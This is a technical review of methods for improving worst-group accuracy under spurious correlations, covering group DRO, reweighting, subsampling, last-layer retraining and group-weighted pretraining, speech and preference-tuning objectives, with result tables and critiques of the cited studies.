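Sagawa and colleagues compared average-loss training, reweighting and group DRO over the same range of weight penalties, and stopped each run when worst-group validation accuracy was highest. For reweighting, they sampled every group with equal probability. Only group DRO could use the adjustment for group size, so they limited this advantage by tuning the adjustment at only one penalty strength. The table shows test accuracies in per cent, with standard errors in brackets for the worst group.

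| Dataset | Average loss, worst group | Reweighting, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | Average accuracy, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 (1.9) | 88.0 (1.3) | 91.4 (1.1) | 97.0 / 95.1 / 93.5 |
| CelebA | 47.8 (3.7) | 83.3 (2.8) | 88.9 (2.3) | 94.9 / 92.9 / 92.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 (1.6) | 64.8 (1.6) | 77.7 (1.4) | 82.8 / 81.2 / 81.4 |

On the two image datasets, reweighting achieved more than 85% of group DRO's gain over average-loss training. The remaining gap between the two methods is about two standard errors on Waterbirds and one and a half on CelebA, so it could partly be chance. On MultiNLI, reweighting did slightly worse than average-loss training and 13 points worse than group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that equal sampling overemphasised the rarest group there at the expense of the others. Group DRO can lower a group's weight once its loss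 has fallen.

### Why subsampling can work where reweighting fails

Reweighting loses its effect in a large model because the max-margin classifier does not depend on the example weights. Subsampling removes examples that the model would otherwise have to fit, so it can change the classifier even without regularisation.

The synthetic dataset from the previous section, with 2,700 majority and 300 minority points, shows the difference. A model had to make up a total squared shortfall of 1,200 by memorising if it relied on the shortcut, and 1,500 if it relied on the core feature. If the developer keeps only 300 majority points, a model that relies on the shortcut still has to memorise all 300 minority points, so its total stays at 1,200. The total for the core feature falls to 300 because the model has only a fifth as many points to fit, so relying on the core feature now requires much less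 memorising than relying on the shortcut.

Sagawa and colleagues tested this in 2020 on CelebA. They kept 1,387 photographs from each of the four groups, or 3.4% of the training data. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best reweighted model, a very small network trained on all the data, had a worst-group error of 25.6% and an average error of 11.3%. On the subset, making the network larger lowered both errors.

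Reweighting resembles subsampling if training stops early. During one pass through CelebA with the groups sampled equally, a network trains on each image of a blond man about 29 times but on only about 43% of the images of non-blond women, so it effectively uses a subsample of the larger group. The resemblance disappears with longer training because the network eventually trains on the remaining images too.

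### How much the discarded data were worth

Even when undersampling discards 97% of a dataset, the discarded examples may contain little information about the minority. In *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2022) ask how well any method could do on the hardest problem of a given kind. They measure how much a classifier's error exceeds the lowest possible error, called its excess error, on test data with equal numbers from both groups.

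In the first case they study, the groups are the two classes. If the smaller one has $n_{\min}$ examples, every method has an excess error of at least

$$\frac{1}{600\,n_{\min}^{1/3}}$$

on some problem, however many majority examples it has. Suppose a developer knows exactly what cats look like but has seen few dogs. To classify an animal, they have to judge whether it is more likely to be a cat or a dog, and uncertainty about the dogs limits that judgement.

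A simple classifier trained on subsampled data achieves the same rate. It divides the range of inputs into about $n_{\min}^{1/3}$ intervals and predicts the more common label in each. Its excess error is at most a constant times $1/n_{\min}^{1/3}$, so no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Halving the bound requires eight times as many minority examples.

The second case has two groups whose inputs differ but for which the same input has the same label probabilities. Here the lower bound depends on the overlap τ between the groups' inputs, from 0 for none to 1 for identical distributions:

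$$\frac{1}{200\,\big(n_{\min}(2-\tau)+n_{\text{maj}}\,\tau\big)^{1/3}}$$

With 100 minority examples, 10,000 majority examples and no overlap, the expression in brackets is 200, and the number of majority examples does not affect it. An overlap of 0.1 raises it to 1,190, so a method that used all the data might beat subsampling.

The proofs cover a single input feature and assume only that probabilities change gradually along it. Real images have more structure, since a waterbird looks much the same on land as on water. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that a method has to use structure of this kind to beat subsampling.

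They also trained neural networks on pictures of 2,500 cats and 500 dogs, holding back a fifth for validation. Adding only dogs raised accuracy on a balanced test set by about six points. Adding only cats had little effect and sometimes lowered accuracy. Adding five cats along with each dog raised accuracy by less than two points more than adding the dogs alone. Results were similar for networks trained with group DRO, so a better objective did not remove the need for minority examples.

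Extra majority data can also do harm. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) traces this to the most extreme examples in each group. With one feature, a max-margin classifier puts its boundary halfway between the closest examples of the two classes. If both classes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the most extreme of 100 examples typically lies about 2.5 from the mean, and the most extreme of 10,000 about 3.9. The larger class reaches further towards the smaller one and pushes the boundary about 0.7 away from the midpoint between the class means. Subsampling the larger class to 100 examples makes the typical extremes equal again.

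If the examples instead follow a uniform distribution, which has no tails, both classes soon cover their whole range and subsampling makes no difference. When the classes are balanced but the groups within them are not, the same effect tilts the boundary towards the spurious feature instead of shifting it.

Chaudhuri and colleagues checked the theory by reducing the internal representation of a trained network to four dimensions and fitting a linear classifier. Balancing the data raised worst-group accuracy from 66% to 89% on Waterbirds and from 40% to 83% on CelebA. The groups had visible tails along the main features, which is consistent with the theory but does not prove that the tails caused the gain.

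### Seven methods with the same tuning budget

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) made the fullest early comparison in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, testing seven methods on four datasets. For each method and dataset, they tried 50 random combinations of settings and ran each five times, 7,000 training runs in total. They chose the settings and the stopping point by worst-group validation accuracy, so every method had group labels for validation. The table shows worst-group test accuracies in per cent.

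| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | No | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 |
| Sampling classes equally | No | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Subsampling classes | No | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 |
| Sampling groups equally | Yes | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
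| Subsampling groups | Yes | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

On average, subsampling groups scored 1.7 points below group DRO, entirely because of MultiNLI. On the other three datasets subsampling was 0.9 points ahead, although the methods that use group labels did not differ significantly there. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic for MultiNLI, where the shortcut helps on few examples. Making the groups equal in size leaves only 9,126 of its 206,175 training examples, and losing that data hurts the network more than removing the shortcut helps it.

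Idrissi and colleagues describe subsampling as seven times faster than group DRO, with a median of 5 minutes per pass through the data compared with 39. The total saving also depends on the number of passes. On CelebA, the best subsampled model needed about 8 passes and the best group DRO model about 15, so the total saving was much larger than the saving per pass. On Waterbirds, however, the subsampled model needed about 175 passes through its 224 images, equivalent to 8 passes through the full dataset, while group DRO needed 6.

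Average-loss training also did far better here than in the comparison by Sagawa and colleagues, reaching 79.7% instead of 47.8% on CelebA and 85.5% instead of 63.7% on Waterbirds. Group DRO's lead shrank from 41 points to 7 on CelebA and from 28 to less than 2 on Waterbirds. A wider search over ordinary settings may therefore provide much of the benefit credited to special objectives on these datasets, provided that the developer chooses among them by worst-group accuracy.

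When Idrissi and colleagues chose models by average rather than worst-group validation accuracy, mean worst-group accuracy fell by 10.4 points for subsampled groups, 14.9 for group DRO and 19.7 for Just Train Twice. Restricting the choice to models with weak regularisation lowered it by 10.3 points for group DRO and 12 for equal group sampling, but only 1.5 for subsampled groups. These results are consistent with the argument that subsampling does not need regularisation to work.

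Subsampling classes, by contrast, can make results worse. On CivilComments it scored ten points below average-loss training. Randomly discarding examples from the larger class can remove most of a rare group within it.

### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a classifier is usually linear, meaning that it computes a weighted sum of the features z(x) that the earlier layers produce from an input x. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) introduce deep feature reweighting (DFR) in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They train a network on average loss, freeze everything except the last layer, and fit a new last layer on a small held-out set with groups of equal size. Because the features are fixed, fitting the new layer is logistic regression, which takes minutes even for a large network.

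It works only if the network has already learned features for the core task. To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds and tested them on birds against a plain grey background. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Training images with a matching background | Test on original backgrounds | Test on grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
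| 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |

With the background removed, a network trained without any mismatched birds did almost as well as one trained on balanced data. The network had therefore still learned to recognise birds, but average-loss training had given the background too much influence on its answer. The grey test is somewhat easier, because it has two groups instead of four, and the networks had already learned many visual features from ImageNet.

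A second experiment used networks without pretraining. Each image had an easy picture of a digit in its top half and a harder picture, such as a car or a truck, in its bottom half. The label depended on the bottom half, but the digit matched the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of training images. At 100%, the networks did not use the bottom half and scored 0% on the worst group. A new last layer could classify the bottom half with close to the best possible accuracy at 95% and 99%. At 100%, it could still do this for simpler pictures, such as digits or clothes, but was less accurate for cars and trucks.

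*SAGE* (2026) reports that DFR reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, compared with 89.9% and 88.9% for group DRO. DFR needs no group labels for the main training set, but it trains on a held-out set that has them. A balanced set from CelebA's validation data has at most 728 photographs, since that data includes only 182 blond men. Kirichenko and colleagues found that held-out data worked much better than data the network had already trained on, probably because features of memorised examples look more reliable than they are.

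The held-out set does not always have to be balanced by group. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* reports large gains using group labels only to choose the model. A related paper by LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, *Saving a Split for Last-layer Retraining can Improve Group Robustness*, found that class balancing alone sometimes accounted for a significant gain.

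It is still unclear why a fresh held-out set helps. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-Layer Retraining* tested whether it counteracts neural collapse, the tendency of a network to map all training examples of a class to nearly the same point. The experiments did not support this explanation.

Retraining the last layer also does not remove the shortcut from the network. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined DFR on medical data and found that it could improve worst-group accuracy but remained susceptible to spurious correlations. If the earlier layers mix the core and spurious features, or never learned the core ones, reweighting the features cannot help.

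### Guessing the groups from a first model's errors

Methods that infer groups start from the observation that a restrained network learns the shortcut first. Its mistakes are then likely to be examples for which the shortcut fails. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use this in two stages:

1. Train a network on average loss for a small number of passes, T, and collect the training examples it misclassifies in an error set E.
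2. Train a second network on data in which each example in E appears λ times and every other example once.

The second network minimises

$$\lambda\sum_{(x,y)\in E}\ell(\theta;(x,y))+\sum_{(x,y)\notin E}\ell(\theta;(x,y))$$

The strongly penalised network that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds misclassified 36 of the 56 training images of waterbirds on land. If its errors formed the error set and λ were 50, that group would count as 1,820 images, about half as many as the landbirds on land. The network's other errors would also count 50 times, whether they came from a neglected group, a wrong label or an unusually difficult photograph. If T is too large, the first network fits every training image and the error set is empty.

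CVaR also concentrates on examples with high losses, but it reselects them at every step, while Just Train Twice selects its set once. Liu and colleagues found that Just Train Twice did substantially better than CVaR on the worst group. Across Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points over average-loss training, closing 75% of the gap to group DRO, and lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points.

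Idrissi and colleagues' comparison casts doubt on this gain. With equal tuning, Just Train Twice beat average-loss training by only 0.6 points on average and did worse than sampling the classes equally, which doesn't require training a first network. Its advantage was clear only on CivilComments.

Just Train Twice also needs a validation set with group labels to tune T and λ, which determine which examples it upweights and by how much. *SAGE* reports a worst-group accuracy on CelebA of 81.1% when the method is tuned with such a set and 40.6% without one. A developer who has these labels could use them to retrain the last layer instead, which gave better results on both image datasets.

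Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, combine the two ideas. They retrain only the last layer and give more weight to examples that the original network predicts poorly. This uses a fraction of the compute needed to train a second network.

### Results without any group labels

Some newer methods try to avoid labels in validation as well. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, waits until the network fits all its training data, when losses no longer distinguish the groups. He then applies a fixed disturbance to every input and records which predictions change. Examples that follow the shortcut share a common rule and usually keep their predictions, while predictions for memorised exceptions change more often. The method needs two predictions per training example and doesn't require choosing when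 to stop training the first network.

On Waterbirds, rebalancing with the examples found in this way raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, about 80% of the gain from using the true groups, which gave 85.8%. But the starting point of 57.3% is low. Idrissi and colleagues reached 85.5% with tuned average-loss training, using group labels only for validation.

The table arranges the results in *SAGE* by the labels each method uses. The third image dataset, MetaShift, appears because it is the only one besides Waterbirds with a result for DISC, which uses no group labels. Dashes mark missing results.

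| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds (%) | CelebA (%) | MetaShift (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 89.9 | 88.9 | – |
| DFR | Validation, including for training the last layer | 92.9 | 88.3 | 72.8 |
| Just Train Twice | Validation, for tuning only | 86.7 | 81.1 | 64.6 |
| Just Train Twice | None | – | 40.6 | – |
| DISC | None | 88.7 | – | 73.5 |

DISC comes close to the labelled methods on Waterbirds and matches DFR on MetaShift, so good results are possible without group labels, but they are less dependable. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* gave group DRO and DFR group labels from an automatic tool, and both generally scored lower than with the true labels because the tool made mistakes. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) still sorts the competing methods by whether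 they need group labels in training, only in validation or not at all. A comparison that ignores this difference can make a method look better only because it had more information.

### Which groups to collect more data for

A developer may be able to collect more minority examples instead of reusing the same few. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask whether the groups should be equal in size. They model the features for the label and the attribute as normally distributed, and derive each group's accuracy for any mix of training data.

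Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ measure how well the features separate the two labels and the two attribute values, and let τ be the classifier's reliance on the attribute relative to the label. If the classifier does not favour either label, its accuracy on a group is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_1\pm\tau m_2}{\sqrt{m_1+\tau^2 m_2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The sign is positive for groups in which the attribute matches the label and negative for the others.

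With both separations equal to 2, balanced data give τ = 0 and an accuracy of 92.1% on every group. Pan and colleagues calculated the mean accuracy over groups for 117,649 mixes, and a tenth of the mixes scored above 91.8%. They conclude that many unbalanced mixes are almost as good as a balanced one.

This conclusion is more reliable for the mean than for the worst group. If τ is 0.1, the mean is also 91.8%, but accuracy is 93.9% on the matching groups and 89.7% on the others. Worst-group accuracy can therefore fall by 2.4 points when the mean falls by only 0.3.

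They propose calculating which small change in the data mix would raise mean group accuracy fastest. This direction differs most from simple balancing when almost all the data have the same label. In three such cases on each of four datasets, following it improved accuracy faster than moving straight towards equal groups. They chose these cases because the theory predicted a large difference, so the average benefit would be smaller. The method needs an estimate of how well the features separate each attribute, although a simpler version uses only the sign of each change.

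The calculated mix also served as the target for resampling a version of Waterbirds. With oversampling, worst-group accuracy rose from 36.6% to 54.1%. With subsampling, it rose only from 83.7% to 84.8%. The result for ordinary subsampling contains an error, because the reported mean over groups, 77.7%, is lower than the reported worst-group accuracy. For last-layer retraining on Waterbirds and CelebA, the unbalanced mix maintained or improved worst-group accuracy, so a developer who cannot find enough minority examples for a fully balanced held-out set can still try the method.

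### Choosing a method

In every case, a reasonable baseline is to train on average loss with equal class sampling, and to tune by worst-group accuracy if group labels are available. The table lists suggested next steps.

| Group labels available | Data | Compute | Method to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training and validation data | A strong shortcut, and enough examples in the smallest group to train on | Limited | Subsample the groups |
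| All training and validation data | A shortcut that affects few examples, or a task that needs most of the data | Enough for many full training runs | Group DRO with strong regularisation or early stopping |
| A held-out set only | Enough examples of each group to fit a linear layer and still check the result | Very little, if a trained network exists | Retrain the last layer on balanced groups |
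| A held-out set only | Too few examples of some group to train on, but enough to compare models | Enough to train two networks for each setting | Just Train Twice, or the cheaper last-layer version by Qiu and colleagues |
| None | Any size | Any | Label a small validation set first; if that is impossible, try a method such as Kumar's, without assuming that it has helped |
| Any, with a budget for new data | Very few examples in the smallest group | Any | Collect more from that group before adding to the larger ones |

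## Making group losses comparable in speech and language models

Group DRO puts the most weight on the group with the highest loss, which makes sense only if equal losses mean equal quality of service. That is roughly true when a model can reach almost zero loss on every group. But no language model can predict every word of a news story, and a speech recogniser accumulates more loss on a long recording than on a short one. A group can therefore have the highest loss even when the model serves it as well as any model could.

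### Two groups with different floors

Suppose the lowest reachable loss is 2.0 for group A and 0.5 for group B, and the current model has losses of 2.1 on A and 1.2 on B. The loss could fall by only 0.1 on A but by 0.7 on B. Group DRO still concentrates on A because A's loss is higher. Even after A reaches its minimum, B's loss could rise to 2.0, four times its own minimum, without changing the objective.

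The group weights make this worse. If a model has reached both floors, each update with a step size of 0.01 still multiplies the ratio of A's weight to B's by exp(0.015). From equal weights, A has 82% of the weight after 100 updates and 99% after 300. After this weight collapse, B has almost no influence on training, and its loss can rise a long way before the weights start to move back.

One repair is to subtract an estimate of each group's floor, called a baseline, before comparing the groups:

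$$\min_\theta \max_g \big(L_g(\theta) - b_g\big)$$

With baselines of 2.0 and 0.5, the excess losses are 0.1 and 0.7, so training focuses on B. It does no harm if every baseline is wrong by the same amount, because only the differences between groups matter. Unequal errors can misdirect training. If the baseline for B came from a poor model with a loss of 1.2, for example, B's excess would be zero and training would no longer focus on it.

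Subtracting a floor also changes the goal. If A consists of speakers with noisy microphones, they still receive the worst transcripts and may still leave the service. Excess loss shows where more training could help, but total loss is closer to what users experience.

### Baselines for topics

In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) introduced this repair for models that predict the next word. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word, where lower is better. A model trained only on Yelp reviews had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews. When they kept the number of training reviews fixed but added news sentences until reviews made up 10% of the data, perplexity rose to 43.

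CVaR over individual sentences did not help. The model's perplexity exceeded 80, because the worst-case set can consist entirely of garbled sentences. Oren and colleagues therefore automatically sorted the sentences into ten topics and applied CVaR to the topics instead. For each topic they also fitted a bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before it, and used its loss as the baseline.

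When reviews made up 10% of the training data, this lowered perplexity on Yelp by 5.5 points compared with average-loss training. On TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which were not in the training data, the reduction was 4 points. Without the baseline, training focused almost entirely on news, which is harder to predict than reviews, and the model did worse on Yelp.

A bigram model gives only a crude estimate of the floor because it ignores everything before the previous word. It will overestimate the floor most for topics where longer context helps, so those topics get too little weight. The experiment shows that a rough baseline can be much better than none, but a developer with very different groups would need to check how the baseline's errors vary between them.

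### Excess loss for choosing pretraining data

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, use excess loss to decide how much of each kind of text to include when pretraining a language model. Their groups, called domains, are sources such as Wikipedia, GitHub and ordinary web pages. The method has three steps:

1. Train a small reference model on a default mixture of domains.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy, with group DRO on its excess loss over the reference model, and record the average weight of each domain.
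3. Discard both models and train a large one on data mixed in those proportions.

Xie and colleagues used two small models, each with 280 million parameters, to choose the training data for a model with 8 billion. Training the small models took 8% of the compute needed to train the large one. On the Pile, a collection of 22 domains, the method raised the share of general web pages from 11% to 61% and cut that of arXiv papers from 10.5% to 0.4%. The large model's accuracy on five question-answering and text-completion tasks rose by an average of 6.5 percentage points, and it matched the accuracy of a model trained on the default mixture in 75,000 steps instead of 200,000.

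Perplexity improved on all 22 domains, including those that now had less data. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable and very unpredictable domains need few examples, and that text of medium difficulty helps with both. Accuracy was lower when they used only the proxy's loss or only the reference model's loss than when they used the difference between them.

These gains were mostly general and did little to narrow disparities. The average loss fell from 1.64 to 1.40 and the worst domain's from 1.71 to 1.46, so the gap between them shrank only from 0.07 to 0.06. The reference model also limits how well the method can find neglected domains. If the default mixture serves a domain badly, the reference model does badly on it too, and the domain's excess loss looks small. Xie and colleagues partly address this by repeating the procedure, using each round's mixture to train the next reference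 model.

The clipping in step 2 introduces another distortion. Group DRO's weight update needs non-negative losses, so the method sets the excess loss to zero on any token (a word or part of a word) where it is negative. If the proxy's loss is 0.2 higher than the reference's on half the tokens and 0.2 lower on the rest, the true average excess is zero, but the clipped average is 0.1. A domain can therefore gain weight merely because the two models disagree more on it.

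Later tests found smaller and less reliable benefits:

- Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Aioli*, trained models with 160 million parameters on six combinations of domains. DoReMi had lower average perplexity than equal mixing on three of them. Its largest improvement was 0.4 points and its largest loss was 6.9. They point out that its update treats each domain separately, although training on one domain also affects the loss on others.
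- Held, Paranjape and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility*, compared nine methods with models of up to 4.1 billion parameters. They gave DoReMi three different reference mixtures. A simple rule that spreads training evenly over the datasets, with a cap on repetition, did better than all the others.
- *Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 36.5% for DoReMi, 35.4% for equal mixing and 37.9% for the best method.
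- *DataFlex* (2026) reports that DoReMi raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 25.17% to 25.62%. Guessing would score 25%, so the lower log perplexity, 3.358 instead of 3.409, is better evidence of a benefit.

DoReMi's weights can be unstable, and in *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) they oscillated widely during learning. Xie and colleagues also found that a larger, billion-parameter proxy gave more weight to a different web dataset and did worse on every domain than a model of the same size trained on the default mixture. A developer choosing pretraining data should therefore compare DoReMi with equal mixing before training two extra models.

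### Why speech losses depend on length

Baselines are harder to find for speech. In *CTC-DRO*, Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025) study recognisers that transcribe several languages, with each language as a group. These models use connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a loss that does not need labels for when each letter occurs in a recording.

The recogniser divides a recording X into D short frames and gives each frame a probability for every letter and for a blank. An alignment assigns one symbol to each frame. To turn an alignment into text, the recogniser merges repeated symbols and then removes the blanks. With three frames and the text "ab", five alignments work: aab, abb, and the three that place a single blank before, between or after the letters. The loss is the negative logarithm of their total probability:

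$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CTC}} = -\log \sum_{Z} \prod_{d=1}^{D} p(z_d \mid X)$$

The sum runs over all alignments Z that produce the correct text. Each alignment's probability is a product with one factor per frame, so it shrinks as the recording gets longer. If every factor is 0.9, one alignment contributes a loss of about 5 for 50 frames and 26 for 250. Longer recordings have more valid alignments, but usually not enough to offset the shrinkage.

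In the data used by Bartelds and colleagues, Spanish had many long recordings, and group DRO gave it a large weight even though it was among the languages the models transcribed best. Dividing each loss by the length of the recording or the transcript did not solve the problem, partly because languages also differ in sound, spelling and recording quality. Bartelds and colleagues knew of no simple speech model that could supply a reliable baseline.

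### Matched batches and smoothed weights

CTC-DRO instead changes the batches and the weight update. Each batch contains recordings in a single language, totalling about 50 seconds, and the algorithm adds up their losses instead of averaging them. If the loss grows in proportion to length, ten 5-second recordings and two 25-second recordings have similar total losses, whereas their average losses would differ by a factor of five. The algorithm updates the weights only after processing at least one batch in every language.

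The new update divides each group's loss by its current weight plus a smoothing parameter α:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g \exp\!\big(\eta_q L_g/(q_g+\alpha)\big)}{\sum_h q_h \exp\!\big(\eta_q L_h/(q_h+\alpha)\big)}$$

A group that already has a high weight gets a smaller increase. If two groups have the same loss but weights of 0.8 and 0.2, then with α = 0.1 the exponent for the smaller weight is three times as large, so the weights move towards each other. As α grows, the current weights matter less and the update approaches that of standard group DRO.

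If the losses stay fixed and every group keeps some weight, the weights settle where $q_g+\alpha$ is proportional to the group's loss. For the groups with floors of 2.0 and 0.5, they settle at 80% and 20% when α is close to zero, and at 86% and 14% when α is 0.1. When α is 1/3 or more, all the weight goes to the group with the higher loss. The smoothing therefore prevents collapse only if α is small enough given the differences in loss.

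With six groups, if the lowest group loss is below 6α/(1 + 6α) of the mean, that group's weight eventually falls to zero. This threshold is 38% of the mean for α = 0.1, 75% for α = 0.5 and 86% for α = 1, the three values Bartelds and colleagues tried. In practice the losses change during training, so the weights may never reach these limits.

The smoothed update also relaxes the worst-group objective. When α is close to zero and the weights have settled, the model's gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of the sum of squared group losses. Training then emphasises groups with high losses instead of minimising only the largest loss. A language with a high unavoidable loss still gets extra weight, but no longer all of the weight.

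### Results on five sets of languages

Bartelds and colleagues tested two pretrained speech models, MMS and XLS-R, on five sets of six languages. In each set, earlier models had done well on two languages, badly on two and in between on the rest. Every language had an hour of training data and ten minutes of test data. For the first two sets, they also trained models on all the available data, the amount of which differed between languages.

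The table shows the character error rate for the worst-performing language in each set. This rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra characters as a percentage of the length of the correct text. It can exceed 100% if the model adds many characters.

| Training data | MMS, average loss | MMS, group DRO | MMS, CTC-DRO | XLS-R, average loss | XLS-R, group DRO | XLS-R, CTC-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
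| Set 1, equal | 60.8 | 86.6 | 56.8 | 64.9 | 78.4 | 57.6 |
| Set 2, equal | 49.4 | 55.5 | 44.4 | 68.8 | 58.8 | 45.0 |
| Set 3, equal | 34.2 | 34.0 | 31.3 | 33.2 | 38.0 | 32.2 |
| Set 4, equal | 24.0 | 21.8 | 18.4 | 29.7 | 25.6 | 24.2 |
| Set 5, equal | 90.0 | 62.2 | 57.5 | 114.8 | 92.9 | 71.5 |
| Set 1, all data | 67.5 | 96.3 | 62.8 | 92.1 | 90.8 | 67.5 |
| Set 2, all data | 66.9 | 105.4 | 48.1 | 97.2 | 102.9 | 51.4 |

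Group DRO had a higher worst-language error than average-loss training in seven of the 14 comparisons, and a higher average error in all of them. CTC-DRO had the lowest worst-language error every time. Its largest reduction relative to average-loss training was 47.1%, for XLS-R on all the data in set 2. It also had the lowest average error in 13 comparisons, with reductions of up to 32.9%. The exception was XLS-R on set 3, where the average error rose from 17.0% to 17.7%.

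Part of the 47.1% reduction comes from a weak baseline. With average-loss training, using all the data in set 2 instead of an hour per language raised XLS-R's worst-language error from 68.8% to 97.2%. Keeping the amounts equal would therefore have achieved about 60% of the reduction without CTC-DRO. CTC-DRO's worst-language error was also lower with equal amounts, at 45.0% compared with 51.4%. It therefore makes sense to try balancing the languages first, and then add CTC-DRO.

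Model selection also favours the DRO methods in this comparison. Bartelds and colleagues chose the average-loss models by their overall loss on held-out data, but the DRO models by the worst language's error. On set 3, the worst language also changed. With MMS, Korean's error fell from 34.2% to 27.6%, which left Khmer as the worst at an unchanged 31.3%.

Removing either part of CTC-DRO made the results on set 5 much worse. Without matched batches, worst-language error rose from 57.5% to 84.6% for MMS and from 71.5% to 115.2% for XLS-R. Without the smoothed update, it rose to 102.1% for MMS and 194.2% for XLS-R. Both of these errors are higher than with standard group DRO, so matched batches alone did not improve on it. One likely reason is that summed losses are larger than averages and move the weights faster.

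During standard group DRO training on this set, a single language held nearly all the weight for long periods. With CTC-DRO, only German and English ever fell below 10% of the weight, and both had low error rates. The benefit persisted with 18 languages. CTC-DRO cut the worst language's error by about 9% when the languages had equal amounts of data, and by 24% for XLS-R when the amounts were unequal.

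### A penalty that does not reach the weights

Another way to prevent collapse is to penalise unequal weights. Johnny, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification*, do this for a model that diagnoses lung disease from scans, with eight groups defined by sex and diagnosis. They add a term to the training loss that grows as the weights w move away from the uniform distribution u:

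$$\sum_g w_g \ell_g + \alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}(w\,\|\,u)$$

However, a separate update sets the weights, and it does not include the penalty. The penalty also does not depend on the network's parameters, so it has no gradient with respect to them. If the code follows these equations, changing α has no effect on training. The reported scores are consistent with this, as they show no steady trend when α rises from 0 to 1 (0.804, 0.759, 0.787, 0.815 and 0.787).

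The penalty works only if it is part of the objective that sets the weights. The best weights are then proportional to $\exp(\ell_g/\alpha)$. At losses of 2.0 and 0.5 with α = 1, they are 82% and 18%, however long training continues.

Another problem is that the update gives a loss of zero to any group missing from a batch. Five of the 734 training scans are of women with squamous cell carcinoma, so about 95% of random batches of eight contain none of them, and each of those batches lowers the group's weight.

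### Preference tuning for several groups of raters

After pretraining, developers often tune a language model on pairs of responses in which a human rater has marked one as better. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the loss is low if tuning has raised the probability of the preferred response more than that of the rejected one. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) reports that DPO steadily increased this margin for majority preferences, while the margin for minority preferences stayed negative and fell further.

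Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, replace the average over all raters with the worst group's loss:

$$\min_\pi \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}_g}\big[-\log \sigma(\beta h_\pi)\big]$$

Here π is the tuned model, $\mathcal{D}_g$ contains the comparisons from group g, and $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt x. The margin $h_\pi$ is the increase in log-probability for $y_w$ minus the increase for $y_l$. β scales the margin, and the function σ turns the result into a probability. The prompt includes the name of the group, so the model can give different answers to different groups.

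In the main experiment, the groups were survey respondents in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The preferred response was the most common answer in a country, and the rejected one was another answer chosen at random. Ramesh and colleagues tuned Gemma-2B, a small language model, with a squared-loss version of the objective. Over five runs, this method lowered the worst group's loss, raised its accuracy and narrowed the gap between groups, compared with tuning on the same loss averaged over all the data. Most of the weight went to two countries on which the model had performed worst before tuning.

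This is a fairly easy test, because a model given the country does not have to compromise between groups. Taking the most common answer also removes disagreement within a country. With individual raters' answers, the lowest possible average loss would depend on how much a group's raters agree. On a single comparison, it is 0.67 if 60% of them prefer one response and 0.20 if 95% do. A group with divided opinions could then receive the most weight even when the model predicts the split exactly.

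In simulations, Ramesh and colleagues found that weighting groups by the inverse of their size came closer to their method when the groups differed only in size. This weighting had no effect when the groups were equal in size but one was harder to learn. They acknowledge that their method offers little advantage when groups are balanced and similarly difficult.

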